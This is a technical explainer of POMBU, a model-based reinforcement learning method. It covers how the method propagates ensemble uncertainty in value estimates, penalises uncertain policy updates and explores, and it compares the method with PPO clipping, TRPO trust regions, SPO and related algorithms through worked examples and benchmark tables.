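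In a toy problem with four plausible models, POMBU's bound on the variance at the starting state is 21.3, about 36% above the true variance of 15.7. The corresponding standard deviations are 4.6 and 4.0, so the relative error in σ is smaller.

The correction is zero if the environment and the policy are both deterministic, because there are then no chance outcomes to average over. It is also zero if the models agree completely, in which case the bound is zero too. In POMBU's theory, randomness therefore inflates an existing σ but never produces one by itself. Noise affects measures based on the total spread of a model's predictions more seriously. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that these measures rise wherever the environment is noisy, even when the data are ample.

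The networks in POMBU's ensemble are deterministic, but its policy samples each action from a normal distribution, so its bound on the value's uncertainty is still somewhat loose. The bound tightens as the policy becomes less random.

Luis and colleagues tested the exact equation on exploration, where the agent adds σ to its value estimates. With the exact equation, the agent found rewards faster than with POMBU's bound in a grid world built to require long-range exploration, and it did better on a pendulum task at all three noise levels tried. On the pendulum, however, averaging the value networks with no uncertainty term was also competitive. With neural networks instead of tables, the exact equation can produce negative variances, so Luis and colleagues had to clip the local terms at zero.

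### When the local term nearly vanishes

The follow-up paper by Luis, Bottero and colleagues (2023), *Model-Based Epistemic Variance of Values for Risk-Aware Policy Optimization*, reports a more serious problem. In many simulated control tasks, POMBU's local term averaged around 0.001, even where separately trained value networks gave very different values for the same state and action. The term measures how much the average value function varies across the next states that the dynamics networks predict. If those states are similar, or if the average value function is flat around them, the term is tiny however much the individual value networks differ. At γ = 0.99, local variances of 0.001 accumulate to a σ of about 0.2. Luis and colleagues also found that such small targets are hard for a network to learn.

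Their algorithm, QU-SAC, builds on soft actor-critic, a widely used algorithm that trains a policy against learned estimates of Q. QU-SAC trains one value network for each network in the ensemble, using rollouts generated by that ensemble member alone. It replaces the local term with the variance of Q across these value networks, and trains a further network to propagate this variance with the factor γ². The policy then maximises the average Q plus λσ, where a positive λ encourages exploration and a negative one encourages caution.

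The substitute is easier to compute, but it counts the same uncertainty many times, because the variance of Q already covers all future steps and the recursion adds it again at every step. If the variance were equal in all states and γ were 0.99, the result would be about 49 times too large, and σ seven times too large. QU-SAC's output is therefore better read as a relative score than as a standard deviation, and λ has to compensate for the scale.

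Luis and colleagues tested the cautious version on offline learning, in which the agent gets a fixed data set and cannot collect more. They used 12 data sets from the D4RL benchmark, covering three simulated robots, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets about 0 and an expert about 100. They also tried a second safeguard that many algorithms use, which is to train two value networks per model and trust the lower estimate. The average scores over five runs were:

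| Method | One value network per model | Lower of two value networks |
|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty term | 48.8 | 70.7 |
| Variance across value networks, not propagated | 55.8 | 72.7 |
| QU-SAC, with the propagated substitute | 70.4 | 70.2 |
| MOPO, which penalises predicted rewards | 52.1 | 66.8 |

The propagated uncertainty helped a great deal when used alone, though about 85% of its lead over the unpropagated variance came from one robot, Hopper. It added nothing on average when combined with the second safeguard. Luis and colleagues suspect that λ, which they fixed at −1 throughout, was too strong for that combination. The best published method in their comparison, CBOP, scored 79.3. This offline comparison tested the substitute and did not include POMBU's own local term.

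### Errors that persist from state to state

The slack from randomness makes σ too large. A failure of the independence assumption can make it much too small.

Any task of fixed length satisfies the first assumption, that the agent never returns to a state, if the time step becomes part of the state. The same posture at step 3 and at step 40 then counts as two states. The second assumption requires the model's errors in those two states to be independent, although one network makes both predictions with the same weights. Neural networks also generalise between neighbouring postures, so a network that overestimates the push from the hind leg in one stride will probably overestimate it in the next. Luis and colleagues write that this violation of the independence assumption "cannot be easily resolved", and O'Donoghue and colleagues place their own use of deep networks "firmly in the territory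 of heuristic".

Suppose each network's predicted reward is off by a constant that differs between networks, with a standard deviation of 0.1 across the ensemble. Over 200 steps, these errors add up to a standard deviation of 20 in the return. POMBU's recursion adds the variances, 200 times 0.01, and gives a σ of 1.4, which is too small by a factor of about 14, the square root of the horizon. In the three-step example above, σ for the first action would be 0.65 instead of 0.38 if one network gave the highest prediction at every step and another gave the lowest.

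The same failure occurs in the two-model chain. If one of the two models is right in every state, instead of each state following one or the other at random, the true variance is about 1, so POMBU's 0.59 is no longer an upper bound.

Researchers who predict physical systems with Gaussian processes, statistical models that give a probability distribution over functions, have studied this error in detail. In *On Simulation and Trajectory Prediction with Gaussian Process Dynamics*, Hewing, Arcari and colleagues (2019) simulated a quantity that keeps 95% of its value at each step and receives an unknown offset. A constant offset adds 20 times its own standard deviation to the long-run spread, while an offset that the simulation redraws at every step adds only 3.2 times. One-step predictions are equally uncertain in both cases, so checking the model one step ahead cannot tell them apart.

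Treating simulated steps as independent underestimates the variance more when the time steps are smaller. In *The Past Does Matter*, Ridderbusch, Ober-Blöbaum and Goulart (2022) solved a simple system that settles towards an unknown resting point. Assuming independence gave about 5% of the true variance when each step covered 10% of the remaining distance, and about 0.5% when each step covered 1%. Weather and ocean forecasting has the same problem. *Accounting for model error due to unresolved scales within ensemble Kalman filtering* (2014) notes that the error variance at first grows with the square of time if the model's errors persist, but only in proportion to time if they are uncorrelated.

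Zhou and colleagues defend the assumption by pointing out that it matches how ME-TRPO and similar algorithms generate imagined rollouts, with a random network at every step. The real environment, however, does not change its dynamics from step to step. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (2018) compares this sampling scheme with one that keeps a single network for the whole rollout. Keeping one network is consistent with the environment's fixed dynamics and makes it possible to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty cleanly.

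The methods that account for persistent model errors all require more computation. *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* (2025) reviews methods that sample whole trajectories from one consistent function, which becomes computationally demanding over long horizons. QU-SAC trains separate value networks, each on rollouts inside a single model, so each network includes that model's persistent errors. This may partly explain why the networks disagree so much more than the local term suggests, although chance differences in training also contribute. The γ² recursion does not account for persistent errors. *Mind Dreamer* (2026) also derives it by adding the variances of independent shocks, but for fully persistent errors the standard deviations would add up, each discounted by γ.

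None of these remedies helps if all the networks share a mistake, because σ then misses it entirely.

### The calibration check

Zhou and colleagues tested their σ on two small tasks in which a point moves in two or three dimensions. In the two-dimensional task, the point starts at a random position in a square of side 4 and moves by up to 0.1 in each direction per step, for 30 steps. The reward is minus the squared distance from the centre. They trained an ensemble of five small networks on 3,000 real trajectories and chose actions with a randomly initialised, deterministic policy. For 5,000 starting states, they divided the difference between the ensemble's predicted Q and the true Q by σ.

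If σ is right, these ratios should follow a standard bell curve, with about 68% between −1 and 1. Once the value network had trained enough, the histograms came close to that curve in both tasks. Strongly persistent errors should have widened the histograms, so such errors were either small in these tasks or offset by something else.

The conditions were close to ideal for the method. The environment and the policy were both deterministic, so Luis and colleagues' correction is zero. The networks predict the change in the state, which here is just the action, so they only had to learn to copy one of their inputs. The two-dimensional task had 90,000 real transitions in a small region of the plane, whereas POMBU's σ matters most where data are scarce. The policy was also fixed and random, so no training had pushed it towards the model's errors. Zhou and colleagues report no such check for Half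 Cheetah or the other simulated robots.

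## Subtracting the standard deviation from the policy objective

Once every imagined action has a σ, POMBU can estimate how likely a policy update is to be an improvement. The plausible models may predict different outcomes for the same update. For example, a change to the cheetah's gait might raise the return by 3 points in one network and lower it by 1 in another. POMBU turns the probability that the new policy beats the old one into a penalty on the update.

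### From a probability to a penalty

The derivation has four steps:

1. The goal is a high probability, across the plausible models, that J(π′) is greater than J(π).
2. Finding J(π′) for every candidate policy would take new imagined rollouts, so the surrogate improvement ΔL stands in for the true one. ΔL is the average, over the old policy's rollouts, of the sum of ρ · A. For a small update it usually has the same sign as the true improvement, because their slopes match at the old policy.
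3. Assume that ΔL roughly follows a normal distribution across the plausible models. The probability that it is positive is then F(mean of ΔL / standard deviation of ΔL), where F is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A quotient of 0 gives 50%, and a quotient of 1 gives 84%.
4. F rises with its input, so a larger mean and a smaller standard deviation both help. Zhou and colleagues therefore maximise

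mean of ΔL − α · (standard deviation of ΔL)

where α is zero or positive and sets the strength of the penalty.

The last step replaces a quotient with a difference, and the two are not equivalent. Maximising the quotient would not determine how large an update should be. ΔL is proportional to the changes in the action probabilities, so doubling every change doubles both the mean and the standard deviation of ΔL, which leaves the quotient and the estimated probability of improvement unchanged.

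The difference also doubles, but its sign depends on the direction of the update. If the quotient is below α, the difference is negative for an update of any size, so it is best not to update in that direction. If the quotient is above α, a larger update always scores higher. α is therefore a threshold on the estimated probability of improvement, about 60% for α = 0.25, 69% for α = 0.5 and 77% for α = 0.75. The following table shows four possible updates with α = 0.5.

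| Update | Mean | Standard deviation | Quotient | Probability of improvement | Mean − 0.5 · standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 84% | 0.50 |
| X at half the size | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 84% | 0.25 |
| Y | 3.0 | 4.0 | 0.75 | 77% | 1.00 |
| Z | 1.0 | 2.5 | 0.4 | 66% | −0.25 |

The objective rules out Z, whose probability of improvement is below 69%. It selects Y from the others, although X is more likely to be an improvement. Zhou and colleagues describe their method as encouraging improvement with high probability, which is true in the sense that it requires a minimum probability and then maximises a cautious estimate of the gain.

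That estimate is a percentile of the improvement. If ΔL is normally distributed, it exceeds its mean minus half a standard deviation in 69% of the plausible models, so with α = 0.5 the objective is the 31st percentile. Delage and Mannor, in *Percentile Optimization in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes with Application to Efficient Exploration*, proposed a percentile criterion as a compromise between optimistic and pessimistic views of an uncertain environment. Their criterion applies to a whole strategy, whereas POMBU's applies to the gain from a single update.

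The threshold has no units. Multiplying all rewards by ten also multiplies the mean and the standard deviation by ten, so the same directions pass. This helps explain why Zhou and colleagues could use α = 0.5 for four simulated robots with very different returns. For tasks of 1,000 steps instead of 200, however, they raised α to 0.75 for Half Cheetah and lowered it to 0.25 for Ant, a four-legged robot.

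ME-TRPO's stopping rule also estimates a probability of improvement, by counting the networks that predict one, and its 70% threshold is almost the same as POMBU's at α = 0.5. ME-TRPO compares full returns between updates, so its rule can only continue or end a round of training. POMBU applies its threshold within each update, so it can rule out one change while allowing another.

Counting also ignores the size of a loss. Suppose four of five networks predict a gain of 1 from an update and the fifth predicts a loss of 1. Counting gives an 80% probability of improvement, and the normal distribution gives 77%. If the fifth network predicts a loss of 3, the count is still 80%, but the mean falls to 0.2 and the standard deviation rises to 1.6, so the normal distribution gives 55%. That is too low as a probability, but the threshold then stops an update that could do serious harm.

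### Approximating the standard deviation

POMBU has a σ for the Q of each action and needs the standard deviation of ΔL, which combines many actions in many states. The first move is to rewrite ΔL in terms of Q:

ΔL = average of the sum of (ρ − 1) · Q(s, a)

This is exact. V is the average of Q over the old policy's actions, so subtracting it from every Q has the same effect as subtracting 1 from every ratio. The ratios depend only on the two policies, which are known, so all the uncertainty about an action is in its Q. Zhou and colleagues then approximate the standard deviation of ΔL by

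P = average over imagined rollouts of the sum of |ρ − 1| · σ

An action whose probability does not change contributes nothing to P, however uncertain its value.

Adding standard deviations in this way gives the right answer only in the worst case, when every error pushes ΔL in the same direction. Suppose a robot in some state chooses between two actions with equal probability. Their estimated Q values are 10 and 9, each with a σ of 2. An update raises the probability of the better action to 57.5% and lowers the other to 42.5%, so the ratios are 1.15 and 0.85. The mean of ΔL is 0.075, and P is 0.30. The true standard deviation depends on how the errors in the two Q values are related:

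| Errors in the two Q values | True standard deviation of ΔL | Probability of improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Always equal and opposite | 0.30 | 60% |
| Independent | 0.21 | 64% |
| Always identical | 0 | 100% |

If the errors are identical, the first action is better by exactly 1 in every plausible model, and the update is certain to help. POMBU's objective with α = 0.5 is 0.075 − 0.15 = −0.075 in all three cases, so POMBU rejects the update.

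Similar actions probably often have nearly identical errors in their estimated values. An action's σ covers everything until the end of the task, so if the local variance is the same at each of 200 steps, the current step contributes only 0.5% of the total variance. Two slightly different pushes with the hind leg lead to similar postures and then to similar futures, so the networks' disagreement about the next few seconds affects both values about equally. This disagreement has little bearing on which push is better, but P includes all of it.

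Using the advantage's standard deviation instead of Q's would remove the shared part, but POMBU's recursion doesn't compute the advantage's standard deviation. It follows one sampled action per step and doesn't track how the errors of different actions are related.

The exploration method in *Optimistic Proximal Policy Optimization* avoids the problem by adding a multiple of the standard deviation of the new policy's whole return to the objective. Differentiating that standard deviation with respect to the policy gives a bonus for each action, proportional to the accumulated variance after that action minus the average for the state. Uncertainty that all actions share therefore cancels out. A cautious version with the sign reversed would push the policy away from uncertain actions. POMBU instead penalizes uncertainty in the improvement, so its penalty resists any change in the probability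 of an uncertain action, including a reduction.

P also adds up standard deviations across states without allowing errors to cancel. Suppose an update affects 100 unrelated states that the robot visits equally often, with a mean gain of 1 and a standard deviation of 4 in each. If the errors are independent, the average gain has a standard deviation of 0.4, and an improvement is 99% likely. P is 4, and using it as the standard deviation lowers that probability to 60%. POMBU with α = 0.5 would reject the update. Real errors are less independent than this. Dependence between errors can also make σ much too small, so P's overstatement of the uncertainty may offset part of that underestimate.

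Two further errors work in opposite directions. Luis and colleagues showed that σ is already an upper bound if the policy or the environment is random. But P uses only the states that the old policy reaches in the average model, so it leaves out the plausible models' disagreement about which states the policy reaches. This omission matters most if the expected gain comes from states that only some of the networks predict the robot will reach. P is therefore usually too large but is not a strict upper bound, and the thresholds of 60%, 69% and 77% follow from the formula but may not match the actual chance of improvement.

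P has a separate term for each sampled action, so an optimiser can compute its gradient from small random subsets of the data, as it does for PPO's objective. Computing the exact standard deviation would require the covariance between the errors of every pair of actions in the batch.

### An earlier limit of the same form

Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, used almost the same expression for offline learning. Their method, Soft-SPIBB, requires in every state that

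sum over actions of e(s, a) · |new probability − old probability| ≤ a fixed budget

where e is an error estimate that shrinks as the number of recorded visits to that state and action grows. Averaging |ρ − 1| · σ over the old policy's actions gives the same sum with σ in place of e. In the example above, it is 0.075 · 2 + 0.075 · 2 = 0.30.

Soft-SPIBB sets a hard limit on the policy change in each state, whereas POMBU subtracts a penalty and can accept a large uncertain change if the expected gain is large enough. Soft-SPIBB measures the change from the fixed policy that collected the data, while POMBU measures it from the policy before the current update. Nadjahi and colleagues argue that when no new data will arrive, a limit like TRPO's or PPO's would be too conservative around a fixed policy. Around a moving one, they say, repeated updates would lead to the policy that is best in the estimated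 model, even where that model is wrong. Soft-SPIBB can keep its limit around a fixed policy because the limit loosens where data are plentiful.

One version of Soft-SPIBB takes probability from the action with the lowest Q and gives it to the action with the largest gain in Q per unit of error, until the budget runs out. This ratio resembles the quotient of mean and standard deviation in POMBU's derivation. Nadjahi and colleagues claimed that their algorithms were provably safe, meaning that with high probability the new policy would not be much worse than the old one. *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (2022) shows that they are not and proposes modified versions. Zhou and colleagues prove no such guarantee for POMBU. Their theorems cover σ and the match between the surrogate and the true improvement at the old policy.

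### The full objective

The mean of ΔL needs an estimate of the average advantage across models. POMBU adds up the predicted rewards from the action to the end of the imagined rollout and subtracts the value network's estimate for the state. The same group then applies PPO's clipping rule to this part, with ε = 0.15, and subtracts the penalty:

L_POMBU = average of the sum of [ min( ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ) − α · |ρ − 1| · σ ]

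With α = 0, this is PPO's objective on imagined data. The penalty uses the unclipped ratio, so it continues to grow after the ratio leaves [1 − ε, 1 + ε].

Zhou and colleagues kept clipping because policy optimisation without a trust region can perform unacceptably badly, as the work on TRPO had shown. The algebra gives a more specific reason, which is that a larger update always increases the penalised objective once the quotient exceeds α. The penalty therefore determines which update directions improve the objective but doesn't limit the size of the update.

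The standard deviation σ covers only errors in the learned model, not errors in the surrogate objective. A perfect model of the two-stride robot would give σ = 0 everywhere, but maximising the surrogate would still lead the policy to push hard every time. Clipping limits how far one batch can move the policy towards such a mistake, and the next batch then contains more of the stumbles.

### The training loop

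Like ME-TRPO, POMBU alternates between real and imagined experience, but it adds a stage for collecting data. The numbers here are for the 200-step Half Cheetah task.

1. Run the untrained policy in the real environment for 10 runs and record the transitions.
2. Train the five networks of the ensemble on all the data recorded so far. Each network holds back its own random fifth of the data and stops training when its error on that fifth has not improved for 25 passes. After the first round, each network continues from its previous weights.
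3. Update the policy 20 times. For each update, generate 200 imagined rollouts with the current policy, train the value network on them, compute σ and the advantage for every action, and make 10 passes over the batch to maximise L_POMBU.
4. Train 10 exploration policies, each starting from the policy that step 3 produced and each on its own 200 imagined rollouts. Run each one once in the real environment and add the transitions to the data.
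5. Return to step 2, for 100 rounds in total.

The learning rate for the policy and the value network falls steadily over the rounds, from about 0.0001 to about 0.00001. In total, the loop uses about 200,000 real steps and 120 million imagined ones. The policy's updates use 80 million of the imagined steps, and the exploration policies use the other 40 million.

### Seeking uncertainty when collecting data

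The exploration policies in step 4 have a different objective. It drops the penalty and adds a bonus to the advantage inside PPO's clipped objective:

A + β · σ, with β = 10

An action with a very uncertain value therefore becomes more likely, even if the model predicts it is somewhat worse than average. The main policy never learns from this objective and benefits only through the real data that the exploration policies collect.

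The penalty and the exploration policies complement each other. Suppose a new stride has a mean gain of 0.15 with a standard deviation of 0.5. The mean divided by the standard deviation is 0.3, which is too low for the main policy to adopt the stride. If the exploration policies try it, the networks learn from the real outcome. The standard deviation might fall to 0.2 with the mean unchanged, which raises the quotient to 0.75 and makes the stride worth adopting. If the stride turns out to be bad, the mean falls, and only a few real runs were affected. Without exploration, the main policy could keep avoiding the stride because data on it are scarce, and so gather no more.

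*Better Exploration with Optimistic Actor-Critic* (Ciosek, Loftin and colleagues, 2019) calls this problem pessimistic underexploration. The paper studies model-free algorithms such as soft actor-critic, which train the policy on the lower of two value estimates. If that estimate has a false peak, the policy concentrates around it and rarely tries actions far from the peak that would expose the error. The paper's algorithm also separates learning from exploration. The main policy learns from the lower estimate, while a second policy chooses the actions in the real environment. The second policy shifts the main policy's average action in the direction that raises an optimistic estimate, which is the mean of the two value estimates plus a multiple of their standard deviation. A KL limit keeps the two policies close.

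In POMBU, clipping and the short training of each exploration policy serve the same purpose as that KL limit. They keep the exploration policies close to the main policy, because real data from a very different policy would provide little information about the states that the main policy visits. POMBU's exploration requires 40 million extra imagined steps, which is much more computation than Ciosek and colleagues need to calculate the shift with a formula each time the agent acts.

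POMBU's bonus has a weakness similar to that of its penalty. It is never negative, and at β = 10 it can outweigh the advantage. Suppose two sampled actions have advantages of +1 and −1 and σ values of 0.5 and 0.3. The bonus changes the advantages to +6 and +2, so the objective raises the probability of both actions. If the bonus were the same for all actions in a state, it would cancel out on average in an unclipped objective, but clipping prevents full cancellation because the sign of the advantage determines which boundary of the band applies.

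*M3PO* (Narendra, Makarov and Panov, 2025) is a more recent method that controls the size of the bonus. It also adds a bonus to the advantage in a clipped update like PPO's, but it measures uncertainty by how far the model's one-step estimate of the value differs from the one observed in the real environment. It subtracts the batch average from the bonuses, so that only the relative order of the actions can change. It then caps each bonus at the size of the original advantage, so that the bonus can't reverse the advantage's sign. For the two actions above, this rule turns bonuses of 5 and 3 into +1 and −1, and the advantages become +2 and −2, so the update still raises the probability of the better action and lowers that of the worse one.

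Narendra and colleagues apply the bonus to their main policy and suggest reducing its weight to zero over training, so that the policy ends up maximising the true return. POMBU's main policy needs no schedule because it never receives the bonus. The drawback is that POMBU always collects real data with policies slightly different from the one it is training.

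## What the penalty changes in one update, compared with clipping and a trust region

POMBU's penalty, PPO's clipping and TRPO's KL limit all restrict how far the new policy's probabilities move from the old ones. The differences are easiest to see for a single sampled action whose probability ratio ρ can move freely.

### A single action

For one sample, POMBU's objective is

min( ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ) − α · σ · |ρ − 1|

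Inside the clipping band, moving the ratio in the favoured direction adds |A| to the objective per unit of movement, and the penalty subtracts ασ. If |A| is larger than ασ, the objective peaks at the boundary, where the ratio is 1 + ε for a positive advantage or 1 − ε for a negative one. If |A| is smaller than ασ, any movement lowers the objective, so it peaks at a ratio of 1.

Let α = 0.5 and ε = 0.15, and suppose two actions both have an advantage of +1. One is familiar, with σ = 0.5, and the other is uncertain, with σ = 3. The table gives the slope of the objective with respect to the ratio. Training raises the ratio where the slope is positive and lowers it where it is negative.

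| Ratio ρ | PPO, both actions | POMBU, familiar action (σ = 0.5) | POMBU, uncertain action (σ = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | +1 | +1.25 | +2.5 |
| Between 1 and 1.15 | +1 | +0.75 | −0.5 |
| Above 1.15 | 0 | −0.25 | −1.5 |
| Ratio that training aims for | 1.15 | 1.15 | 1 |

PPO raises both ratios to 1.15, while POMBU raises only the familiar action's ratio. For an advantage of 1, the cutoff is σ = 2. An action with σ = 1.9 has the same target ratio as one with σ = 0.1, but its objective has a much smaller slope, so its ratio may not reach the target before the update ends. The penalty therefore mostly determines which actions' ratios may change, and does not scale each change to the uncertainty.

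The row for ratios above 1.15 covers the case where a large gradient step carries a ratio too far. PPO's slope is zero there, while POMBU's penalty lowers the familiar action's ratio towards 1.15 and the uncertain action's towards 1. This correction is proportional to σ, so where σ is zero it disappears and the objective is identical to PPO's.

### Actions that share a state and a network

In practice no ratio moves freely, because the probabilities in a state must sum to 1. Suppose a state offers two equally likely actions with advantages of +1 and −1. The better action has σ = 0.5 and the worse one has σ = 3. Taken alone, the better action's ratio should go to 1.15 and the worse one's should stay at 1, which is impossible. Moving probability from one action to another pays only if

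difference in advantage > α · (sum of the two σ values)

Here the difference is 2 and the right-hand side is 1.75, so the update takes place, and the uncertain action loses probability even though its own term alone would leave that probability unchanged. With σ = 4 for the worse action, the right-hand side is 2.25, and the penalty also prevents the probability of the well-understood action from increasing.

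The policy network also couples the samples. For Half Cheetah, each update uses 40,000 sampled actions, but Zhou and colleagues' policy network has only about 5,700 weights. Every gradient step therefore moves thousands of ratios together. *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019) proves that a step on PPO's overall objective can push a sample's ratio further out when it is already outside the band. With POMBU's penalty, this can happen only if the other samples outweigh that sample's own correction, which is easy if its σ is small.

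Coupling also makes the threshold less erratic than the single-sample analysis suggests. POMBU computes each advantage from one imagined rollout, so an individual A can exceed ασ by chance. But similar actions in similar states share their gradient, and inside the band their slopes average to the mean advantage minus α times the mean σ, so the threshold applies roughly to groups of similar samples.

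### The first gradient step

The function |ρ − 1| has a slope of −1 below ρ = 1 and +1 above it. At ρ = 1 the slope is undefined, and automatic differentiation in the standard machine-learning libraries sets it to zero. Every ratio equals 1 when an update starts, so the penalty adds nothing to the first gradient.

The first step is therefore the same as PPO's, which follows the ordinary policy gradient (*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, 2026). It raises the probability of the uncertain action as readily as that of the familiar one. From the second step on, the ratios differ from 1, and the penalty pushes the uncertain action's ratio back toward 1. A step of fixed size then tends to overshoot, so the ratio oscillates around 1 instead of settling.

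This matters little for Half Cheetah, because POMBU makes 10 passes over the 40,000 samples in groups of 500, which gives 800 gradient steps per update, and only the first has no penalty. But in an implementation with one gradient step per batch, the penalty would have no effect at any α. In *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models*, Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues (2026) point out that a quadratic penalty on the ratio also has no effect with a single step on the full batch, so it gives the same update as clipping.

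### The penalty as a distance between policies

The **total variation distance** (TV) between two policies in a state is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability. If an update changes two actions from 50% each to 57.5% and 42.5%, the distance is 0.075. With p as an action's old probability and q as its new one, the average of |ρ − 1| over the old policy's actions is

sum of p · |q/p − 1| = sum of |q − p| = 2 · TV

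which is 0.15 in the example. If σ were the same for every action, POMBU's penalty would therefore be 2ασ times the total variation distance, summed over the steps of the rollout. That is an ordinary distance penalty. What sets POMBU's penalty apart is that σ differs from action to action.

Clipping is related to the same distance, because if every ratio stays within ε of 1, the average of |ρ − 1| is at most ε and the distance is at most ε/2. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization with Sample Reuse* (2021) describes PPO as approximately enforcing this limit, but warns that the first gradient steps can overshoot it by a wide margin if the learning rate is too high. *Fibration Policy Optimization* (Li, Tsu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a version of TRPO with a total variation penalty is equivalent to a clipping rule in which all sampled actions in a state share one budget. Each action's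 clipping width is the budget minus the deviations of the others. In continuous tasks, a batch almost never contains the same state twice, so this formula gives each action a fixed width, much as in PPO.

Pinsker's inequality connects total variation to the KL divergence that TRPO limits:

TV ≤ √(KL / 2), so the average of |ρ − 1| is at most √(2 · KL)

TRPO's usual limit of 0.01 therefore keeps the average deviation below about 0.14, close to POMBU's ε of 0.15. But a small average deviation doesn't guarantee a small KL divergence. If a policy stops taking an action it used to take 1% of the time, its total variation distance from the old policy is only 0.01, and its KL divergence is infinite.

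Su and colleagues use the same inequality to limit how many samples clipping can affect. The share of actions whose ratios deviate from 1 by at least ε cannot exceed the average deviation divided by ε. For an update with a KL divergence of 0.001 and ε = 0.15, that share is at most 30%. Clipping therefore affects few actions when updates are small, whereas the penalty applies to every action whose ratio has moved.

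TRPO's KL divergence and POMBU's penalty on |ρ − 1| also grow at different rates. If an update moves the mean of a Gaussian policy by d standard deviations, the KL divergence is d²/2, while the average of |ρ − 1| is about 0.8d for small d. The expected gain is also proportional to d at first. In a promising direction, the gain therefore exceeds a KL penalty if the step is small enough. A penalty on |ρ − 1| shrinks in proportion to the gain, so if it outweighs the gain at d = 0.1, it also does at d = 0.001. This means POMBU's penalty can rule out a step altogether, whereas TRPO's limit only sets its length.

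Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Simple Policy Optimization*, rewrite the bound of Achiam and colleagues in terms of the ratio. Multiplied by 1 − γ, it reads

(1 − γ) · [J(π′) − J(π)] ≥ average of ρ · A − γM′/(1 − γ) · average of |ρ − 1|

This has the same form as POMBU's objective before clipping, with γM′/(1 − γ) in place of ασ. The weight γM′/(1 − γ) guards against error in the surrogate, not in the model, and is the same for all actions. Because M′ shrinks with the update, this weight does not rule out small steps the way ασ does.

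Lascu, Šiška and Szpruch (2025) prove in *PPO in the Fisher–Rao geometry* that maximising the penalised objective exactly in every state never lowers the return, whatever constant weight the penalty has. The old policy scores zero on this objective, so the new policy's average advantage in each state must be at least as large as its penalty, and therefore not negative. The same argument works if the weight varies with σ. But it requires exact advantages, and POMBU has only the learned model's estimates, so the guarantee would cover only the predicted return.

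Lascu and colleagues nevertheless reject this penalty as "implicit and thus impractical", because computing the best new policy requires knowing in advance whether each ratio will end above or below 1. Gradient ascent avoids this problem by using the side of 1 that each ratio is currently on, but this causes the jitter around 1.

### Why neither safeguard replaces the other

| Method | Measures | Limits | Leaves out |
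|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | Average KL divergence between the old and new policies | The size of the whole update, to δ | Errors in the advantage estimates |
| PPO | The ratio of each sampled action | The gain from moving a ratio past 1 ± ε | Errors in the advantage estimates, and a way back for ratios past the boundary |
| POMBU's penalised objective | The ratio of each sampled action, and the σ of its value | The same gain as PPO, and changes to actions whose advantage is below ασ | Errors that all the networks share |

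Clipping limits how far the policy moves, regardless of how much evidence supports the predicted gain. Schulman and colleagues call the clipped objective a pessimistic bound on the surrogate, but it is lower than the surrogate only when the policy changes a lot. Within the clipping range, however wide, PPO's objective gives a guess the same weight as a well-tested prediction.

The penalty depends entirely on disagreement among the networks. When they all make the same mistake, σ is zero, and only clipping limits the damage until new real data can correct them. Clipping also limits the size of every policy change that the penalty doesn't prevent, such as the change to the familiar action.

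*Uncertainty-Aware Policy Optimization* (Queeney, Paschalidis and Cassandras, 2021) makes a similar separation for TRPO with small batches of real data. Its lower bound on the improvement is the estimated gain minus two terms, one that grows with the distance between the policies and one that grows with the standard deviation of the estimated gain. The second term has the same form as POMBU's penalty, but the uncertainty comes from noise in the batch instead of errors in a model.

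UA-TRPO combines both terms in a single trust region. It adds a matrix of gradient noise, weighted by c, to the Fisher matrix F, so c = 0 gives ordinary TRPO. For a policy with one parameter, F = 1 and a trust-region limit of 0.01, TRPO's step is 0.14. If the weighted noise term adds 3 to F, the step shrinks to 0.07. UA-TRPO shortens a step in an uncertain direction, while POMBU's objective can reject it.

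### Other penalties on the ratio

Several later methods penalise the ratio directly to fix problems with clipping. None of those described below weights the penalty by a learned model's uncertainty.

Xie and colleagues replace clipping with a quadratic penalty in their algorithm, SPO:

ρ · A − |A| / (2ε) · (ρ − 1)²

The factor |A| puts the maximum at a ratio of 1 + ε for any positive advantage and 1 − ε for any negative one, the same targets as in PPO. For A = 1 and ε = 0.15, the slope falls steadily from +1 at a ratio of 1 to zero at 1.15 and −1 at 1.30. SPO therefore pulls a ratio above 1.15 back down, but it would raise the ratio to 1.15 for both the familiar and the uncertain action.

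Xie and colleagues compared SPO with PPO on six simulated robot tasks, first with a three-layer policy network and then with seven layers. They recorded the largest batch average of |ρ − 1| during training. For SPO, it stayed below 0.2 on every task at both depths. For PPO with three layers, it stayed below 0.23 on four tasks but reached the thousands on the other two, and with seven layers it ranged from 113 to over 4,000. Each algorithm had the higher return on three of the tasks when the network had three layers, but SPO had the higher return on all six with seven layers. They kept the same settings for the deeper networks, so a lower learning rate might have helped PPO.

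Çağatan and colleagues applied SPO's penalty to language models and compared it with GRPO, a clipped relative of PPO that scores each answer against other answers to the same question. GRPO became unstable at around 8 passes over the same batch and collapsed at 16 in most settings. The quadratic penalty kept training stable for longer and reached similar accuracy on mathematics problems, though rewards rose more slowly at first. *Sample-Efficient Model Predictive Control via Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) uses the same penalty in a planner that samples many candidate control sequences and shifts towards the better ones.

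These results suggest replacing clipping in POMBU's objective with SPO's penalty, which none of these papers tests. For a positive advantage, the best ratio would then be 1 + ε · (1 − ασ/A), or 1 if that expression is below 1. The ratio would rise to 1.11 for the familiar action and stay at 1 for the uncertain one. Unlike POMBU's present objective, this one would shrink each change gradually as σ rises.

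Lascu and colleagues also use a squared penalty, but they multiply it by the old policy's probability of the action, which lets them prove convergence for exact updates. Their method roughly matched PPO overall on five robot tasks and six Atari games, but it was more sensitive to its penalty weight. On Walker2d, it scored about 0.1 on a scale from the worst run to the best, while PPO scored 0.55 to 0.71. It caught up only after they made the penalty more than 100 times as strong.

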